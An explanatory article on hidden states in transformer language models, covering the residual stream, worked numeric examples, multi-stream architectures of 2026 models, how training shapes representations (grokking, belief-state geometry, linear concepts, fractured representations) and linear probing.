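# Hidden states in large language models: what they are, how training shapes them, and why they are not fully understood

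## What is a hidden state, and where does it sit in a transformer?

A hidden state is the list of numbers, or vector, that a transformer language model computes for one piece of text after one layer of processing. The transformer, a neural-network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017, is the basis of nearly all large language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The model passes its input through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a new vector for every piece of the input. These vectors are called "hidden" because they lie between the input and the output, where a user does not see them, but anyone with a copy of the model can print them.

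Explaining what the numbers mean is much harder. Engineers choose how long the list is, but training determines what it represents by repeatedly adjusting the model to improve its predictions. Nobody decides in advance that a certain pattern should stand for France or for the past tense. Researchers have to work out afterwards what each pattern represents by studying the vectors, and the methods they can use depend a good deal on how a transformer builds and uses those vectors.

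### From token to prediction

A model given the input "The capital of France is" first splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It then looks up each token in the embedding matrix, a table with a row of d numbers for every vocabulary entry. The length d is several thousand in large models and stays the same throughout the network. The row for "is" becomes the first hidden state at that position, h(0). It depends only on the token, so "is" starts from the same vector in every text.

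Each layer then makes two additions to that vector. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) sets out the arithmetic for decoder-only transformers, which generate text from left to right. The first addition comes from attention, which in a standard transformer is the only step that moves information between positions. An attention block contains several heads. Each head multiplies the state at the current position by one matrix to form a query, and multiplies the states at this position and all earlier ones by another matrix to form keys. The dot product of the query with each key (the sum of their entry-by-entry products) gives that key's position a score. The head scales the scores and turns them into positive weights that sum to one. It uses these weights to average another set of vectors, the values, which it also computes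 from the states, and a final matrix brings the average back to length d. If the state at "is" holds information about France, some head has moved it there from an earlier position.

The second addition comes from the feed-forward block, or MLP, which works on each position separately. It multiplies the state by one matrix, passes every number in the result through a nonlinear function on its own, and multiplies the outcome by a second matrix to get d numbers again. Over one layer the state changes as follows:

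h(l+1) = h(l) + attention output + feed-forward output

Here l counts the layers. The feed-forward block reads the state after attention has already made its addition, so the order matters. Modern models also normalise what each block reads. In full, a layer computes

m = h(l) + Attention(Norm(h(l)))

h(l+1) = m + FeedForward(Norm(m))

where attention also has access to the normalised states at earlier positions. The usual form of Norm today, RMSNorm, divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned constant, its gain. Only the copy that a block reads goes through this step. The sum itself passes on to the next layer unnormalised.

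That running sum is the residual stream. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) describes it as a memory that all layers read from and write to. Blocks only add to the sum, so a later block can cancel an earlier contribution only by adding its opposite. The sum tends to grow with depth, and because every block's output is added with a weight of one, each layer's share shrinks, as *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) notes. Engineers have recently tried to address this.

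After the last layer, the model normalises the state once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which gives one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. The model picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the process for the next position.

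### A worked example with two numbers

Suppose a model has one layer, no normalisation and hidden states of only two numbers. Its vocabulary is just "Paris", "Rome" and "the", with unembedding rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0) respectively. A token's logit is the dot product of its row with the final state. The table shows the computation at the position of "is".

| Source | Vector it adds | Paris logit | Rome logit | "the" logit |
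|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Attention | (1.0, 0.2) | 1.0 | 0.2 | −1.0 |
| Feed-forward block | (0.5, 0.3) | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| Final state (sum) | (2.0, 1.0) | 2.0 | 1.0 | −2.0 |

Softmax first exponentiates the scores, giving e² ≈ 7.39 for Paris, e¹ ≈ 2.72 for Rome and e⁻² ≈ 0.14 for "the". It then divides each result by their total, 10.24, which gives probabilities of about 72%, 27% and 1%.

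Because the final state is a sum and the unembedding is a matrix multiplication, each logit splits exactly into one part per block. The logit for Paris is one point higher than the logit for Rome here. Attention supplied 0.8 of that difference, the feed-forward block 0.2 and the embedding none. Ferrando and colleagues write out the same decomposition for a full model, and researchers use it to find which components push most directly towards a given answer. Normalisation complicates the split a little, because it divides the state by a number that depends on all the contributions together. The root mean square of (2, 1) is 1.58, so a final RMSNorm with gains of one would shrink the logits to 1.26, 0.63 and −1.26 and change the probabilities to about 62%, 33% and 5%. The split still works if one holds the divisor at 1.58.

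### Weights, neurons, caches and recurrent states

The unembedding rows in the example are weights, as are the embedding table and all the matrices inside the attention and feed-forward blocks. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. The vector (2, 1) is a hidden state, which the model computes from this text and which would be different for another text. A downloaded model includes its weights but has no hidden states until someone runs it on an input.

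Language model researchers use "neuron" to mean one of the numbers in the middle of a feed-forward block, just after the nonlinear function, not a coordinate of the residual stream. Each neuron has a fixed output vector of length d, which is a row of the block's second matrix. The block's output is the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by its neuron's current value. In the example, the addition (0.5, 0.3) could come from one neuron with the value 0.5 and the output vector (1, 0.6), or from several neurons together.

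Hidden states also differ from the key-value cache. When a model generates text, it stores the keys and values of earlier positions in this cache so that it does not have to recompute them at every step. A standard layer computes them from its own input hidden states, as the WeChat AI Team explain in *Hidden Decoding at Scale* (2026). In a standard transformer, earlier hidden states affect later positions only through the cache and the token that the model chose. The cache grows with the length of the text, whereas a hidden state always has the same length. In the team's own WeLM models, later layers instead compute keys and values from an earlier layer's hidden states.

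The term "hidden state" is older than the transformer. A recurrent neural network, the usual design for text before 2017, reads one token at a time and updates a single hidden state, so everything it retains about the past has to fit into that one vector. A transformer instead updates the hidden state at each position from layer to layer, and each new position starts from an embedding. Some current models have both kinds of hidden state. In Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model from Alibaba's Qwen Team, three out of four layers replace ordinary attention with a recurrent mechanism that compresses the preceding text into a fixed-size matrix, according to *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026). That matrix is a hidden state in the older sense and is separate from the residual stream.

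### Why a single coordinate need not mean anything

The first coordinate of the state in the worked example happens to equal the logit for Paris, but there is a mathematical reason to expect that a single coordinate in a real model, such as coordinate 2,017, does not stand for anything in particular.

If we rotate the whole two-number space by 45 degrees, the final state (2, 1) becomes (0.71, 2.12). The unembedding rows rotate by the same angle, so Paris becomes (0.71, 0.71) and Rome becomes (−0.71, 0.71). The logit for Paris is now 0.71 × 0.71 + 0.71 × 2.12, which is still 2, and the other logits are also unchanged, so nobody could tell the two versions apart from the model's outputs alone. But the first coordinate, which used to track Paris, is now proportional to the Paris logit minus the Rome logit, and the second is proportional to their sum.

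The same trick works in an idealised transformer of any size. Ferrando and colleagues state it for a network that multiplies its input x by two matrices in turn, giving xW₁W₂. Inserting a rotation O and its inverse between them gives xW₁OO⁻¹W₂, which is the same output, but the intermediate vector is rotated. Every transformer block reads from the residual stream through a matrix and writes to it through another. So one can build O into the embedding and every matrix that writes, and O⁻¹ into every matrix that reads, without changing the model's behaviour on any text. RMSNorm does not prevent this, because a rotation leaves a vector's length unchanged and the learned gains can go into the matrix that follows. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the entries, which singles out one direction (the vector of all ones) but still no individual coordinate.

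A rotation preserves lengths, angles and dot products. This is one reason researchers look for meaning in directions, which may involve thousands of coordinates at once. Although the architecture does not require individual coordinates to mean anything, trained models may still treat some axes differently, because common training algorithms such as Adam scale their steps separately for each weight, and that scaling depends on the choice of axes.

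This freedom does not extend to neurons, because the nonlinear function acts on each of them separately. The simplest such function replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get (1.41, 0), which the function leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). The choice of axes therefore affects what the network computes, and so, according to Ferrando and colleagues, a neuron is more likely than an arbitrary coordinate to be meaningful on its own. How often neurons are meaningful in this way has to be tested by experiment.

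### Additive does not mean linear

The residual stream is a sum, and people who work on language models often call it linear. John Hewitt argues in *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* that the architecture does not guarantee linearity in a strong sense, where adding a vector to a hidden state halfway through the model would shift the final state by a predictable amount, and adding twice as much would shift it twice as far.

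A late hidden state is the sum of everything the earlier blocks wrote, but what each block writes depends on what it reads, so doubling a change to an early state need not double its effect on a later one. Suppose the first coordinate of a state is 1, and a neuron in a later block adds to that coordinate any amount by which it exceeds 1.5. Without intervention, the coordinate stays at 1. If a researcher adds 1, the coordinate becomes 2, the neuron adds another 0.5, and the final value is 2.5, a shift of 1.5. If the researcher adds 2 instead, the neuron adds 1.5 and the final value is 4.5, a shift of 3.5, more than double the first. In a real model, thousands of neurons in every layer respond like this, the normalisation divisor changes, and attention may weight other positions differently.

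Hewitt also points out that the weak kind of linearity is trivial. Even a network without residual connections, where each layer replaces the previous state, is "linear" in its layers' outputs, with weight one on the last output and zero on the others. Each block starts by multiplying its input by a matrix, but this doesn't make the linearity less trivial, because a nonlinear function comes immediately after.

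One objection in Hewitt's note is weaker for current models. Hewitt argues that a feed-forward block's output is not a weighted sum of its neurons' output vectors, because a normalisation step follows the second matrix. In the arrangement that Ferrando and colleagues describe as standard, normalisation comes before the block, so the output is exactly such a sum. Hewitt's main conclusion still holds, because the neurons' values depend nonlinearly on the input.

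Two assumptions remain safe. The logits are a linear function of the final normalised state. And for a small enough change to a hidden state in one particular text, the effect on later states is approximately linear, because the network has a derivative there. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* builds a reading tool on that fact. Only experiments can show how large a change the approximation can handle. It has often worked better than the architecture alone would lead us to expect, and Hewitt suggests that residual connections may make it easier for training to find functions that behave additively. On this view, methods that add vectors to hidden states, or read words from them in the middle layers, have to be judged by their results.

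### Wider streams in the models of 2026

The description above assumes one vector per position, but several of the leading open-weight models of 2026 no longer work that way.

The main alternative to the single stream goes by the name of hyper-connections. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives the update as

X(l+1) = B X(l) + C F(A X(l))

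X is now a table of n rows, each a vector of length d, and F is an attention or feed-forward block. The n numbers in A combine the rows into one vector of length d, which the block takes as input in place of an ordinary hidden state. The n numbers in C distribute the block's output over the rows, and the n × n matrix B mixes the rows. A, B and C all depend partly on the current input. In the original version, training often became unstable in deep networks because repeated multiplication by B could amplify the signal. DeepSeek's *mHC* (2025), short for manifold-constrained hyper-connections, addresses this by keeping the entries of B nonnegative and making every row and column sum to one, so mixing cannot increase the signal's overall size.

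DeepSeek kept the parallel streams in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), with a more efficient implementation. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model with four streams and a modified form of the same scheme, and Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* lists a four-stream version in GLM-5.3-Flash. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next also has four parallel branches, but no matrix B. Every block writes to each branch with its own weight, and each branch remains a plain running sum. Parallel streams are attractive because they widen the hidden state with little extra computation. In *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture*, test models with one stream averaged 50.9% on nine benchmarks. Four streams with fixed reading and writing weights raised the average to 52.5%, and weights that depend on the input raised it to 54.5%.

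Moonshot AI took another route with Kimi K3, whose weights it released in July 2026. *Attention Residuals* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposed that each block read a weighted sum of earlier outputs at the same position, rather than an equal-weight sum. The weights come from a softmax, like those that attention uses between positions. Kimi K3 uses a coarser form in which ordinary addition continues inside groups of layers and the model stores one summary per group, as Raschka explains in *attention residuals*. The model has a width of 7,168 and 93 layers in eight groups (*Low-Rank Attention Residuals*, 2026), so the deepest blocks combine at most nine vectors (the finished summaries, the current partial sum and the embedding).

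In such models, "hidden state" can mean more than one thing. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) uses the term for the whole table of n × d numbers. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*, use it for the vector in a single stream. One could also reserve it for the vector that a block takes as input. The whole table is closest to the old meaning because it contains everything that later layers at that position can use. In DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has four streams of 4,096 numbers each, the table holds 16,384 numbers. The corresponding set in Kimi K3 is the nine vectors, or about 64,500 numbers.

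The distinction matters in DeepSeek-V4-Flash because, as Zhao and colleagues found, its four streams differ and the model uses more than one of them. The streams are identical when they enter the first layer, but from the next layer on their average cosine similarity is only 0.40, where 1 means that vectors point the same way and 0 means that they are at right angles. A typical block spreads its reading over about two streams. Streams 0 and 1 dominate most reading in the first half of the network, and streams 2 and 3 in the second. When the researchers forced every block to read from, or write to, only its two strongest streams, perplexity (a measure of prediction error) rose by 12–14%. With three streams it rose by at most 2.7%. A researcher who examined one stream throughout would therefore miss a good part of what this model uses. Earlier work on much smaller models had found a single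 dominant stream, which suggests that the number of streams a model relies on varies with scale or training.

The Qwen Team found that branches also differed in how far they carried information. In each of five trained models, one branch carried information over long distances, typically about 11 layers, while the other three connected blocks closer together. In one 20-layer model, the first layer's token-mixing block supplied 13.8% of the input to attention in layer 15, compared with 2.0% in a matching model with a single stream. These shares are exact because each branch is a sum. Hewitt's caution still applies, because the shares measure each block's contribution on a given text and do not predict the effect of changing it.

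DeepSeek's design keeps the freedom to rotate, provided all four streams are rotated in the same way, because A, B and C only weight whole streams against each other. Qwen's design does not, because its blocks read the branches through a gate that multiplies each coordinate by its own input-dependent number. Since the gate acts on each coordinate separately, much as the nonlinear function acts on each neuron, a single coordinate in Qwen's model has a better chance of meaning something.

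*Hidden Decoding at Scale* describes models in which one token can have several hidden states at the same layer. Its largest models enter each token four times in a row, each time with a different embedding, and predict the next token only from the fourth copy. In the first two thirds of the layers, each token therefore has four hidden states per layer, three of which are used only for intermediate computation. In the last third, where layers take their keys and values from earlier hidden states, the training system processes only the fourth copy.

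Most existing methods for interpreting language models are designed for a single residual stream and, as *Ablate and Rescue* observes, do not carry over directly to models with several. In a single-stream model, a hidden state is the vector of d numbers at one position after a given layer.

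## How does training give hidden states content that nobody specified?

Before training starts, engineers choose the width d, the number of layers, the training text, the loss (the number that training is meant to reduce) and the optimiser (the rule that turns errors into changes to the weights). They also fill the matrices with random numbers. None of these choices gives a meaning to any direction in the hidden states. The loss depends only on the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next.

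### From a wrong guess to a change in the weights

At one position in a text, the loss is

loss = −log p(correct next token)

This is the cross-entropy loss, which *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-Token Prediction in Linear Models* (2024) sets out formally. The loss is zero if the model gave the right token a probability of 100%, and about 1.31 if it gave 27%. Training adjusts the model to lower the average loss over every position in a very large body of text. Most contexts can continue in several ways, so a model gets the lowest average loss by matching its probabilities to how often each continuation occurs.

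Suppose the two-number model from the worked example is only partly trained. At the end of "The capital of Italy is", it computes its final state of (2, 1) and gives Paris 72%, Rome 27% and "the" 1%, but the right word is Rome. The gradient of the loss at the final state is the direction in which a small change to the state would raise the loss fastest. For softmax and cross-entropy, the gradient is the sum of all the tokens' unembedding rows, each multiplied by that token's predicted probability minus its true probability (one for the right token, zero for the others).

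0.72 × (1, 0) + (0.27 − 1) × (0, 1) + 0.01 × (−1, 0) ≈ (0.71, −0.73)

Subtracting this gradient from the state gives a new state of about (1.29, 1.73), which raises Rome's probability from 27% to 59% and lowers Paris's to 38%.

Training changes the weights that produced the state, not the state itself. Backpropagation calculates how much each weight contributed to the error by applying the chain rule of calculus backwards from the loss. Suppose the feed-forward addition of (0.5, 0.3) came from one neuron with the value 0.5 and the output vector (1, 0.6). The gradient for that output vector is the neuron's value times the gradient at the state, or (0.35, −0.37). An optimiser that subtracts a tenth of this gradient changes the vector to about (0.96, 0.64), which alone raises the probability of Rome from 26.5% to 27.2%. The gradient for the neuron's value is the dot product of its output vector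 with the gradient at the state, about 0.27. Because this is positive, the loss would fall if the neuron were less active on this text, and backpropagation uses this gradient to calculate the gradients for the weights that determine the neuron's activity.

The same signal reaches every earlier layer. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so a small change to an early state carries through unchanged to the final state, along with any changes it causes in the layers between. The gradient at the early state is therefore the gradient at the final state plus a term for those indirect effects. Attention also carries gradients back to earlier positions. If a head at "is" read from "Italy", the error at "is" changes the weights that produced the hidden state at "Italy". Training therefore shapes that state to help predict words several positions later as well as the token right after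 "Italy".

A model could in principle lower its training loss by memorising continuations one at a time, without learning anything general. Two small cases in which researchers knew what an ideal solution looked like show how training can lead to something more abstract.

### A network that learned to add on circles

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, where sums wrap round like hours on a clock, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The input was "a b =" and the output was the sum. The network received the numbers as 113 unrelated tokens. Each hidden state had 128 numbers, and the feed-forward block had 512 neurons. The network was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and quickly learned to answer those perfectly while failing on the rest. Its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to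 nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

By studying the weights, the researchers found that the trained network did trigonometry. For a whole number k, let w = 2πk/113. The embedding turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), which places it on a circle, and does the same with b. Attention and the feed-forward block then combine the two angles, using identities such as

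cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

The output matrices give each candidate answer c a logit proportional to

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

This needs only a matrix multiplication, because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers for each c. The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct sum.

With only one circle, a small error could lead the network to the wrong answer. For 100 + 20 with k = 14, the right answer, 7, scores 1, but 15 scores 0.998. The network used five circles, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, though nobody chose circles or these values of k. If all five circles count equally, 7 scores 5 and 15 scores only about 1.4, because the other four circles place 15 farther from 7.

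The researchers tested the explanation by altering the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably, while removing everything except those frequencies lowered it by 70%. When they kept only the ten directions in the neurons' activity that carry a sine or cosine of the sum, the loss halved. Deleting just those ten raised it to 5.27, worse than random guessing. The explanation is unusually complete, though it took much manual work on a very small network.

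Memorisation and circles both fit the training data, so the data alone did not determine which the network used. Nanda and colleagues argue that weight decay caused the switch from memorisation to circles. Weight decay steadily pulls all weights towards zero during training. The network memorised the training pairs in the first 1,400 passes. Over the next 8,000, it built the trigonometric solution, with no visible improvement on unseen pairs. It then lost the memorised answers, which needed larger weights, and accuracy on unseen pairs jumped. Without weight decay or some other regularisation (pressure towards simpler solutions), their networks did not generalise. With enough training data, the gap in performance between seen and unseen pairs disappeared.

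Later work has confirmed the circles but narrowed what can be concluded from them. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) gives a theory for two-layer networks in which the random starting weights determine which frequencies each neuron ends up with. Researchers have also found a rival mechanism, called "Pizza" to distinguish it from the original "Clock". According to *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), a Clock network adds the two angles, whereas a Pizza network adds the two points on the circle as vectors. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that which one appears can depend on training settings. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), the Clock's cosines explained 81% of the variance in artificial Pizza logits, so a good fit to the expected formula is not enough to identify a mechanism.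 *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) also shows mathematically that training a single neuron on this task need not leave it with a single frequency.

*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that a transformer's embedding uses only a few frequencies for multiplication modulo a prime, much as in addition. The pattern appears when the analysis writes each nonzero number as a power of the same base and orders the numbers by exponent. Modulo 7, for instance, every nonzero number is a power of 3. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, their product is 3⁵, or 5, so multiplying the numbers means adding their exponents. Networks had previously seemed to use every frequency at once, which the paper attributes to the method of analysis. Apparent disorder in a network may just be a regular structure that nobody has yet described in the right terms.

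### Beliefs about a process that the model never sees

In modular addition the inputs determine the answer, but a language model usually has to predict from incomplete evidence. Its best prediction depends on what it can infer about whatever is producing the text.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, studied this with artificial processes called hidden Markov models. Such a process is always in one of a few modes. Its mode determines the chances of each token and of each next mode, but only the tokens are visible. (Statisticians call the modes "hidden states", but they belong to the process, not to the transformer.) An ideal predictor that knows the process keeps a probability for each mode and updates these beliefs by Bayes' rule after every token:

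new belief = b T(x) / sum of the entries of b T(x)

Here b is the row vector of current probabilities. T(x) is a matrix whose entries give, for each pair of modes, the probability of producing token x and moving from the first mode to the second.

One example is a process that repeats the pattern 0, 1, R, where R is a random bit. Its three modes are "about to write 0", "about to write 1" and "about to write a random bit". The table shows an ideal predictor that starts reading at an unknown point in the pattern.

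| Tokens seen | Belief: 0 is due | Belief: 1 is due | Belief: random bit is due | Chance that next token is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

After "1, 0" and after "0, 1" the next token is equally uncertain, so a model could treat the two cases alike if it only had to predict that token. But the token after next is a 1 with probability 75% in the first case and certainly a 0 in the second, so a model that discarded the distinction would predict worse one position later. Because training sums the loss over all positions, next-token prediction can reward a model for keeping information that it does not yet need.

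The main experiment used a process with three modes and three tokens. An ideal predictor's belief about the current mode consists of three probabilities that sum to one, so it can be drawn as a point in a triangle. For this process, those points form an intricate fractal. The researchers trained a transformer on the tokens alone, then used linear regression to look for a plane in its 64-number final hidden states that matched the beliefs. They found the same fractal, which emerged gradually during training and still appeared when they fitted the regression on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the fractal collapsed to a point, so the regression was not simply forcing the data into the expected shape.

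In another process, the third token of each group depends on whether the two random bits before it are equal. The process has 36 distinct belief states, many of which predict the same next token. The researchers did not find the geometry of these states in any single layer, but they found it when they joined the hidden states of all layers. Distances between the model's representations matched distances between the ideal beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) much better than they matched distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). A distinction that does not affect the next-token prediction can therefore be present earlier in the network and absent from the last hidden state.

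These processes had three to five modes and two or three tokens. Shai and colleagues also did not test whether the transformer uses the beliefs to make its predictions. Natural language would require far more belief dimensions than a hidden state has numbers, so a transformer would have to compress any such representation. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) proposes one form of compression, in which a transformer keeps separate beliefs about independent parts of a process in subspaces at right angles to one another.

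*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) reports the most realistic controlled test. The language model Gemma-2-2B wrote about 102 million tokens of ordinary-looking text while Jerpelea nudged its hidden states in one of eight unrelated directions. The active direction usually stayed the same from one token to the next and occasionally moved to a neighbour on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a new model with 110 million parameters on the text alone. An ideal observer who knew the whole setup could pick the active direction 76% of the time. A linear map from the new model's hidden states picked it 58% of the time and predicted the ideal observer's beliefs with an R² of 0.49. A control model whose training text jumped between the same directions at random reached an R² of 0.41, so most of the fit came from recognising the directions, and only the remaining 0.08 came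 from learning how they follow one another. The ring was clearer in how the model arranged the eight directions. Among all 2,520 possible circular orders, the true one fitted best, which was not the case in the controls.

The evidence is thinner for models trained on real text. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched large pretrained models for such structures and found one candidate that passed a predictive and a causal test. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) found that language models use curved surfaces to represent their estimates about numerical sequences, but did not extend the result to ordinary language.

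### Why concepts become directions

In both cases, a matrix multiplication can recover the sines or the beliefs from what the network computes. The tasks do not require this linear structure. Shai and colleagues mention a hand-built transformer that predicts the 36-belief process perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. Something about training seems to favour linear solutions.

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation based on a simplified model of language. Each token stands for a combination of yes-or-no concepts, such as royal or not and male or female. A context may settle only some of these concepts. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles royalty but not gender. A concept is linear if changing it always moves the representation in the same direction, so that "king" minus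 "queen" is parallel to "man" minus "woman".

Part of the explanation follows directly from the softmax. Let f be the final hidden state and g(y) the unembedding row of token y. The model's log-odds for two tokens are then

log [p(king) / p(queen)] = f · (g(king) − g(queen))

because the sum in the denominator cancels. Now suppose that in every context that leaves gender open, the odds of male to female are the same whatever the other concepts are. A well-trained model then has to give f · (g(king) − g(queen)) the same value as f · (g(man) − g(woman)) for all such states f. The two differences must therefore be equal, apart from any part at right angles to all those states. The condition holds if the concepts are independent of one another, but that is a strong assumption for real language. In most texts, the odds of king to queen are not those of man to woman.

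Jiang and colleagues therefore add an argument about gradient descent that does not rely on matching odds. If the context establishes that the person is female, the probability of "king" should be close to zero. Under a softmax, a probability can approach zero only if the difference between two logits keeps growing. Training therefore keeps lengthening the vector that separates "king" from "queen", and its direction converges on the one that separates female from male contexts by the widest margin. The same contexts push "man" and "woman" apart, so their difference converges on the same direction. They prove this for a simplified part of the training problem. With suitable starting values, they also prove that the difference vectors between contexts align with those between tokens.

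In simulations with three to seven concepts, the average cosine similarity between difference vectors for the same concept was at least 0.97. The theory predicts that this should hold to some degree in real models, and the researchers tested it in Meta's LLaMA-2-7B. The average difference between French and Spanish versions of the same sentences lined up better with differences between matching French and Spanish tokens than with most unrelated concepts, though less closely than in the simulations. This supports the account without showing that it is the main cause in a full transformer. The proofs treat each context as a vector that training can move freely, rather than one that layers must compute. They also cover only the final hidden state and the unembedding, so they do not directly explain why middle layers should have linear structure.

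Not all concepts fit on a single line. Jerpelea notes that researchers now allow for concepts that lie on low-dimensional curves, such as days of the week on a circle. The modular addition network also uses circles, each of which needs two directions.

### Disorganised internals behind correct outputs

Training may not always find structure as tidy as in the examples so far, even when the data contain it. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) proposes the fractured entangled representation hypothesis, which holds that conventional training tends to split what should be one concept into disconnected pieces that do the same job in different contexts (fracture), and to mix these pieces with unrelated ones so that changing one disturbs another (entanglement). The paper compares the result to code that repeats the same logic in several places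 instead of defining a function once.

Kumar and colleagues' main evidence comes from very small networks that each draw one picture. The input is a pixel's position and its distance from the centre, and the output is the pixel's colour. Running the network on every position draws the whole picture, and each neuron's activity can be drawn in the same way. The original networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked, while an evolutionary algorithm changed the networks behind them. One line of breeding led to a network that draws a skull. Kumar and colleagues converted this network to ordinary layers, gave it new random weights and trained it by gradient descent to draw the same skull.

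The two networks produced almost identical pictures but differed internally. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared early and persisted through the layers, and separate neurons corresponded to features like the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the neurons showed irregular patches, and symmetry appeared only at the output. Changing a single weight in the evolved network could widen the mouth or close one eye, but in the trained network it distorted the whole skull.

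Kumar and colleagues still found disorder in the trained network when they tried a different set of axes. This is evidence against the possibility that its structure was simply hidden in combinations of neurons, as the structure for multiplication was hidden from the usual analysis. Their changes to the weights are better evidence, because the resulting pictures do not depend on how anyone describes the neurons. It is less clear how far the comparison generalises, because they studied three pictures (a skull, a butterfly and an apple) and each network learned from a single image. People had also selected the ancestors of the evolved networks over many generations, often for qualities such as symmetry. The researchers do not blame gradient descent alone. When earlier work used the same evolutionary algorithm to reproduce Picbreeder images as fixed targets, the networks were much more bloated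 than the originals.

The first of two replies in 2026 suggests that the network's design matters. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the sparse wiring of an evolved network and retrained its weights from random values. Gradient descent then found partly organised features, many of them symmetrical. More regular features also appeared when they took densely connected networks and repeatedly removed neurons that duplicated others, in one case reducing 5,477 weights to 343. To measure organisation, they changed one weight at a time and asked a vision-language model whether the picture still showed the same object. Networks pruned to the same number of weights by three standard methods scored zero, and scores with their own method peaked at a particular depth for each picture. Gradient descent therefore doesn't always produce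 disorganised features, though it avoided them only under narrow conditions.

The other reply is to change the training. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), including two of the original researchers, trained a second network to compress the first network's internal activity, and penalised the first network when its activity was hard to compress. With this penalty, networks that drew the butterfly became more symmetrical inside, although not with every random start. The researchers also applied the method to a two-layer transformer learning division modulo 97. With weight decay alone, the transformer typically needed 98,000 steps to generalise. Adding the most effective version of the penalty, which acted on attention patterns, cut this to 8,000. Regular internal structure can evidently help a network to generalise, at least on a task with such a regular solution.

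### Does the hypothesis hold for language models?

Kumar and colleagues' evidence from language models is mostly indirect. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in three out of three trials, but failed three times with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. They take this as a sign that the model used separate mechanisms for what should be one skill. GPT-4 no longer made the mistake, but behaviour alone cannot show whether the mechanisms had merged or the model still handled the cases separately and got more of them right.

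They also cite studies of models' internal workings. A transformer trained on moves in the board game Othello tracked the state of the board, but partly through many narrow rules, each tied to particular squares. Other researchers found that language models do arithmetic with a collection of heuristics, and that Anthropic's Claude added 36 and 59 partly by combining the numbers' approximate sizes. By contrast, Nanda and colleagues found a single trigonometric procedure in a network trained only to add. But a model may combine several partial rules in the same way for every sum, which would not be fracture as the hypothesis defines it. Showing fracture would require finding separate mechanisms for the same operation in different contexts.

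Sheppard and colleagues call the evidence on language models contradictory. They cite the smooth, regular curves on which models represent counting, days of the week and colours as evidence for unified representations. As evidence against them, they cite a finding that GPT-5 followed instructions 18.3% less well after changes to a prompt that did not affect its meaning. They suggest that topics with plenty of training data develop unified representations while sparsely covered topics remain fractured. Testing this would require a way to measure fracture in a large model, where nobody can plot a neuron's response to every possible input.

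## How do researchers find a concept in a hidden state?

Researchers studying a large model usually start from a concept rather than a neuron. They collect texts that do and do not involve the concept, run the model on them, and look for a pattern in the hidden states that separates the two groups. The pattern may reflect something simpler than the concept. For example, if the concept is fear and every frightening text in the collection contains the word "afraid", the pattern may only indicate that the word is present.

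It helps to call a representation an "abstraction" only if different expressions of the same idea share it and the model's later computation uses it. The expressions may differ in wording, language or modality (a picture of a dog and the word "dog"). Probes mostly provide evidence about the first condition, while patching and steering are needed to test the second.

### Reading a concept with a probe

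Suppose a researcher wants to find fear. The researcher runs the model on many labelled passages, some frightening and some not, and saves one hidden state h from the same layer for each. The next step is to fit a vector w and a number b so that

p(fear) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

comes out close to one for frightening passages and close to zero for the others. This is a linear classifier, the usual kind of probe. Fitting changes only w and b, and the language model stays as it was. The researcher then checks the probe on passages that played no part in the fitting.

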